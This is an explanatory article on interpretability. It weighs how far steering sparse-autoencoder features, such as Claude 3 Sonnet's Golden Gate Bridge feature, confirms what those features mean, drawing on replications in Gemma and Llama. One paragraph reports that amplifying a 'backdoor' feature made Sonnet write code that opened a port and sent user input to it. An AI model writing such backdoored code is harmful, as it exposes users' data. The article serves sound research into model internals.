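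Clamping the feature is clearly different from using a system prompt, but it differs from finetuning more in how Anthropic found the change than in what the change is. Wherever the feature is inactive, the clamp adds the same vector, $c\,\mathbf{d}$. An engineer could get almost the same effect by permanently adding that vector to the layer's output, which would be a small edit to the model's parameters. Finetuning could in principle produce the same edit, but it would need examples of the desired answers, and nobody would know in advance which parameters it would change.

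The change is "surgical" in that it uses a single direction at a single layer, but it is also large and applies to every token, whether or not the bridge is relevant.

Steering a model by adding a vector to its activity was not new either, and clamping an inactive feature does exactly that. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thought much of the excitement came from people who had never come across steering. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, he calls the study "a difference in degree not kind", though he was fairly sure that Sonnet was the largest model he had seen anyone steer. John Pressman, another commenter there, replied to critics who saw only steering "with extra steps". He argued that researchers impose their own categories on the model when they build a steering vector for a concept they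 have chosen, while a dictionary learned without labels can reveal more about the categories the model uses.

Templeton and colleagues tried an older method, steering vectors, on seven concepts for which features had steered the model successfully. It failed for five, including code errors, secrecy and sycophancy, but worked about as well as features for gender bias and agreement. The comparison is tilted towards features, because the team included only cases where features had worked and used very few examples to make the steering vectors. They acknowledge that with more examples, steering vectors might do as well as features or better.

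## Does steering confirm what a feature means?

Steering supports a feature's label, but more weakly than the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration suggests. If turning up a feature makes Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is probably roughly right. The result doesn't show that the label is neither too broad nor too narrow, or that the model uses the feature in the same way at normal strength. In October 2024, Anthropic tested 29 other Sonnet features and could not always predict their effects from the text that activates them. Researchers studying open models have since found many features that steer badly or have misleading labels, although those models are small and their dictionaries have far fewer features.

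### The argument from steering to meaning

Templeton and colleagues labeled features based on the text that activates them, then steered the features on prompts where they were inactive. They did not use the steered output to choose the labels, so output that matches a label is independent support for it.

How much support it gives depends on how likely the same output would be if the label were wrong. Let $E$ be the observation that the model calls itself the Golden Gate Bridge. By Bayes' rule, $E$ multiplies the odds of label $L_1$ against label $L_2$ by

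$$\frac{P(E \mid L_1)}{P(E \mid L_2)}$$

Suppose the chance of $E$ is 0.9 if the feature represents the bridge, 0.6 if it represents San Francisco's landmarks in general, since the bridge is the most famous of them, and 0.001 if it represents recipes. The experiment then favours the bridge over recipes by a factor of 900, but over landmarks by a factor of only 1.5. Steering is good at ruling out absurd labels but does little to show how broad a feature's meaning is, which is the harder question for a feature that fires weakly on other landmarks.

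Some of the paper's other experiments are more demanding because the model had to do something rather than just mention a subject. Turning up the backdoor feature made Sonnet write code that opened a port and sent user input to it. With the unsafe-code feature at five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and never released the memory. A feature that only made security vocabulary more likely would probably not have produced actual memory errors.

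The feature for awareness of gender bias is harder to interpret. It fires on text about professions where one gender far outnumbers the other. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, Sonnet normally offered versions with both "he" and "she". With the feature set to five times its maximum, it used feminine pronouns and explained that women have historically dominated nursing. But someone who knew only the label could just as easily have predicted that the model would avoid assuming the nurse was a woman, so the result does little to confirm the label.

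### What a feature does at normal strength

Steering usually clamps a feature to values well above its natural maximum, so it can push the output towards a topic even if the feature has no such effect in ordinary use.

Suppose the later layers produce text about the bridge when the activity along some direction $\mathbf{r}$ exceeds 10. The feature's decoder vector overlaps with $\mathbf{r}$ by only 0.2, so the two directions are about 78° apart. At its natural maximum of 8, the feature contributes $8 \times 0.2 = 1.6$, well below 10. Clamped at 80, it contributes 16, and the model writes about the bridge. A random direction clamped at 80 would typically contribute only about 1.3, because its overlap with $\mathbf{r}$ in a space of 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.016. Successful steering therefore shows that the feature is related to what the model uses to write about the bridge, but perhaps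 only loosely.

The team suspects that several related features normally act together. If so, clamping one of them at ten times its maximum activation makes it substitute for the others, and the result is partly evidence about the group as well as the feature.

Setting features to zero on ordinary prompts is a better test of normal use. Templeton and colleagues did this for two prompts, including the one about Kobe Bryant, and compared how strongly each feature fired with how much removing it changed the answer. The two were only weakly correlated (0.12). Of the ten most active features on the Bryant prompt, three were among the ten with the largest effects. These results don't make the labels wrong, because a correctly labeled feature can be irrelevant to the question.

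### Seven vectors built from a few examples

If simpler directions steer the model just as well, successful steering is not evidence that the dictionary has found the model's own units. Templeton and colleagues compared features with steering vectors on seven concepts. The vectors matched the features on two and failed on the other five, which gives the dictionary only weak support. The researchers adjusted the strength of each vector by hand, and they warn that this search was not systematic and that the experiments need more thorough work. They also had only one or two examples of each concept. Two passages that differ in secrecy also differ in length, tone and subject, and a vector made by subtracting the model's activity on one from its activity on the other includes all of these differences.

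The team also looked at the text that most strongly activated the directions they had built from examples. They could not interpret any of these directions, apparently including the two that steered well. A direction can therefore steer the output as intended without having a recognisable meaning on the input, so successful steering alone cannot establish that a feature has one.

### Twenty-nine features for bias and politics

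In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues noted that their results could mislead them if a feature's effects differed from what its activations suggest. They had seen no evidence of this at the time, but Anthropic reported some evidence of it five months later in its study of social bias.

The researchers chose 29 features, most of them related to social bias or political views, and steered Sonnet with factors from −20 to 20. They tested it on multiple-choice questions, sampling ten answers to each. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, held up fairly well for all 29 features with factors between −5 and 5, and dropped sharply outside that range. Scores on PubMedQA, a test on medical research, followed a similar pattern.

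*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) reports that with the gender bias feature at a higher factor, 12, the model answered the prompt about the nurse with remarks about men and women in elementary school teaching. The factors seem to be multiples of a feature's maximum activation, as in the original paper. If so, the best-known result, with the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, lies outside the range in which Sonnet kept its abilities on these tests.

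Researchers at Microsoft found a related problem in 2024 when they amplified a refusal feature in the small model Phi-3 Mini. The model resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful answers. But its benchmark scores fell, even on harmless questions unrelated to refusal, which one would not expect from the label "refusal".

Within the range from −5 to 5, many of the Sonnet features had the effects their labels suggest. Turning up a feature for neutrality and impartiality tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of social bias. But some features also had large effects on other subjects:

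| Feature, turned up from −5 to 5 | Effect on its own subject | Effect on another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score rose by 10% | Age bias score rose by 13% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers rose by 50% | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9% | Not highlighted |

Steering with the abortion feature changed answers about immigration much more than steering with the immigration feature did, although the abortion feature does not appear to fire on text about immigration. Anthropic's researchers had identified the features by the contexts in which they fire. They conclude that there is a disconnect between these contexts and the behaviour the features produce, and they see no inherent reason why the two should correspond.

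The abortion feature's effect on immigration answers doesn't necessarily show that the feature has two meanings. A feature that represented only opposition to abortion could have the same side effect, because Sonnet seems to associate the two issues, as many people do. Durmus reports an experiment with ordinary prompts that didn't mention immigration. Sonnet chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when the prompt described it as generally supporting abortion rights, and 51.45% of the time when the prompt described it as generally opposing abortion.

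The immigration feature's weak effect points to a different problem. According to its description, the feature fires on the idea of immigrants taking jobs from native workers, but it would presumably also fire on an article that rejects this idea, so the label gives the topic but not the opinion expressed about it. Anthropic makes the same point about features for discrimination, which may affect discrimination in the output without predictably increasing or decreasing it.

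The study covered only 29 of the millions of features, and the small number of sampled answers made the results noisy. It had the great advantage of using Sonnet itself, with features from the original dictionaries.

### Steering against prompts and simpler methods

The Sonnet experiments don't show how often steering works across a large set of features. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested this on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They sampled 500 labelled features per layer from existing dictionaries for two layers of each model. For each label, they steered the model while it answered ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept.

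Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer that scores zero on any of the three gets zero overall, so one that mentions the bridge constantly but ignores the question gets zero. To be fair to each steering method, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept using half of the instructions, and reported scores on the other half.

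| Method | Average overall score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a common form of finetuning | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Feature from a sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six answers steered with a feature scored above zero. The difference method uses the same kind of steering vector that Templeton and colleagues tried, but with 144 examples per concept. This time it did better than the features, which supports their warning about drawing conclusions from one or two examples.

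A low score on the benchmark doesn't show that a feature's label is wrong, because the benchmark mostly measures how useful steering is. A feature might represent the Golden Gate Bridge perfectly and still work poorly for getting a helpful, fluent answer that mentions the bridge.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method could detect a concept in text, which is more relevant to what a feature means. Their measure was the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The feature with the matching label scored 0.695 on average. When they ignored the labels and chose the feature that best detected the concept in a set of training examples, the score on new examples rose to 0.917. So the dictionary often contained a much better detector of the concept than the feature labeled with it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatically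 written labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract meanings.

The features that were better at detecting a concept were not better at steering. They averaged 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 for features chosen by label. If a feature's response to a concept and its influence on the output reflected the same meaning, one would expect better detectors to steer at least somewhat better.

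### Features that detect and features that act

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that responding to tokens in the input and promoting them in the output are often two different roles. They sampled 100 features from each layer of the two Gemma models and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder vector most directly promotes. A feature got a high input score if it also fired most strongly on those tokens, and a high output score if amplifying it after the neutral prompt "In my experience," made those tokens much more likely.

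Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. One early feature fires on the word "primary". Increasing it moderately made the model write about a teacher, and increasing it further made the model repeat the word "school". The label "primary" correctly describes when the feature fires, but the effect of increasing it resembles what usually follows the word.

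Arad and colleagues then returned to the benchmark and dropped features with low output scores. In one layer of the larger Gemma model, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546, above the 0.322 that Wu and colleagues had reported for the difference method. This result is useful to anyone who wants to steer a model with features. But if researchers keep only the features with a strong effect, they learn little about the rest from the success of those they kept.

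*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not necessarily the best for producing it.

Features in the middle layers, where the Sonnet dictionaries come from, scored low on both measures. They may represent things that a list of tokens can't capture. Someone could ask for a bridge in many ways without using the word, and a feature for the idea of a bridge doesn't have to make any one token more likely right away. The Gemma results give a reason to test firing and influence separately, but they don't show that the bridge feature lacks either.

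### An Eiffel Tower version of Llama

Anthropic's demonstration looks surprisingly successful next to these scores. Such a result can depend heavily on the settings, as an attempt to build an Eiffel Tower version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows. The chosen feature came from the middle of the model, and the text that activated it most strongly was clearly about the tower. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77, so Anthropic's usual range of five to ten times the maximum would be about 24 to 48, but values above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

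The best setting was about twice the maximum, and even that did not work for every prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but when asked for business ideas, it did not obviously mention the tower. At 11, its business ideas mentioned the tower, but its answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive nonsense.

On 400 instructions, scored much as in the Gemma benchmark, the steered model averaged 0.44, while a model given a simple prompt about the tower averaged 1.67. Fixing the feature at a set value worked better than adding a constant amount. Steering eight features for the tower in four layers improved the results only slightly, perhaps because the features were redundant.

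It is unclear why Sonnet tolerated such high multiples. One possible reason is that the same multiple of a feature's maximum can be a larger change in one model than in another. In this part of Llama, the activity vector typically has a length of around 15, so ten times the feature's maximum would add a vector about three times as long. Ten times the bridge feature's maximum could have been a milder change in Sonnet if that maximum was small compared with the length of Sonnet's activity vector. Anthropic has not published the numbers needed to check this.

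### Coffee, coffins and Morocco

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results of the Sonnet study and then tested how far they generalise. They used Llama 3.1 8B with a public dictionary of 32,768 features for each of its 32 layers, accessed through the website Neuronpedia. A language model had written the feature labels. They counted a feature as interpretable only if it fired reliably on a concept and steering it changed that concept in the output.

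The reproduction succeeded with a coffee feature from layer 18, which fired on coffee in English, German and Japanese but missed specialist terms such as "ristretto" and "portafilter". It fired more strongly on sentences rated as more relevant to coffee on Anthropic's four-level scale. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but turning the feature up made it write about coffee. Turning the feature down stopped it from naming coffee as the Brazilian crop in a Swedish breakfast.

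Three more abstract features also passed both tests. They represented sadness and regret, hypothetical phrases such as "would have", and lists. Turning up the list feature changed an explanation of photosynthesis into a labelled list.

Other features did not behave as their labels suggested. The steering coefficients below multiply the feature's vector directly, so a coefficient of 10 does not mean ten times the feature's maximum activation.

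| Label | Layer | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| References to coffee | 29 | Fires on "coff", including in "coffin" |
| Morocco and related concepts | 18 | Fires on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | 18 | Also fires on "exposure" in photography |
| Tennis | 16 | At 1, the favourite sport changes from baseball to soccer; at 2, to tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 15 | At 5, the favourite drink is coffee; at 6 and 8, the answer begins with tea |
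| Pigeons and airborne topics | 18 | The example of a bird changes from a hummingbird to an American robin |

The coffin example is the most useful one for judging whether steering shows what a feature means. Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, which it normally continued with "coffin". With the coffee feature set to −20, it used other words instead, such as "casket". The effect of steering matched the inputs that activated the feature, but both contradicted its "coffee" label.

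If the researchers had only turned the feature up, they might have seen the model write about coffee, which is a much more common subject than coffins, and concluded that the label was right. The funeral prompt exposed the mistake because "coffee" and "coff" predict different results for it. Researchers could test the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a similar way by turning it down while Sonnet writes about Alcatraz or the Brooklyn Bridge. If the feature represents only the Golden Gate Bridge, a moderate reduction should make little difference to what Sonnet writes about either.

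The evidence that steering is fragile is less conclusive. Ronge and colleagues generated the text with some randomness but fixed the random seed, so each strength has one published continuation. When a model gives several sports similar probabilities, even a small, irrelevant change could turn baseball into soccer. Sampling many continuations at each strength would show whether the tennis feature really favours soccer at low strengths. They also report a qualitative observation that steering generally worked best in the middle layers, often caused chaos in early layers and had little effect in late ones.

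### Five features for coffee

Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels can distinguish related features. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, including one for cafés and coffee culture and one for drinks, particularly wine and coffee. For each feature, they chose ten words or phrases that closely fitted its label, such as "WiFi" for cafés and "Pinot Noir" for wine and coffee. They then measured how strongly all five features responded to each list, after adjusting for differences in scale.

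If the labels were accurate, each list should have produced the strongest response in its own feature. This happened for two of the five lists, and chance alone would produce one such match on average. The list for coffee's cultural significance, for example, instead produced the strongest response in the general coffee feature, and the list for coffee-related experiences did so in the café feature.

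At least one of the failures seems to come from the label. The feature for wine and coffee did not fire on the word "coffee" by itself, but fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison". The feature may well have a single meaning, something like the contents of a cup, that the label describes badly. Other failures are harder to explain this way. For example, a feature in layer 15 with a label about climate change fired on more than 96% of all tokens.

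Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but fired on different parts of a text and had different effects when steered. Ronge and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus less on what a feature seems to represent and more on whether they can predict the effect of changing it. They selected their examples, as Anthropic had, so their work shows that such failures are easy to find but not how common they are.

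### Do these problems apply to Sonnet?

Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude, so they assumed that different models develop broadly similar features. The assumption is more plausible for some of their findings than for others.

The "coff" feature comes from layer 29 of 32, close to where the model outputs tokens. Features for pieces of words are probably more common there than in the middle of Sonnet. But the "mor" and "exposure" features come from layer 18, so the problem is not limited to the final layers. Dictionary size could also matter. A dictionary with 32,768 features may have room for only one "exposure" feature, while one with 34 million could have separate features for radiation, photography and new experiences. The bridge feature responds strongly to Chinese, Russian and Greek sentences, so it cannot simply be a feature for a piece of a word, like "coff".

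A larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which could make related features harder to tell apart. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, has close neighbours for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Templeton and colleagues did not report the effect of clamping these neighbours to high values. If clamping the Alcatraz feature also made Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, the same answer from clamping the bridge feature would be evidence for a group of San Francisco features, not for the precise meaning of one. If it made Sonnet describe itself as an island prison instead, the case for the bridge label would be much stronger.
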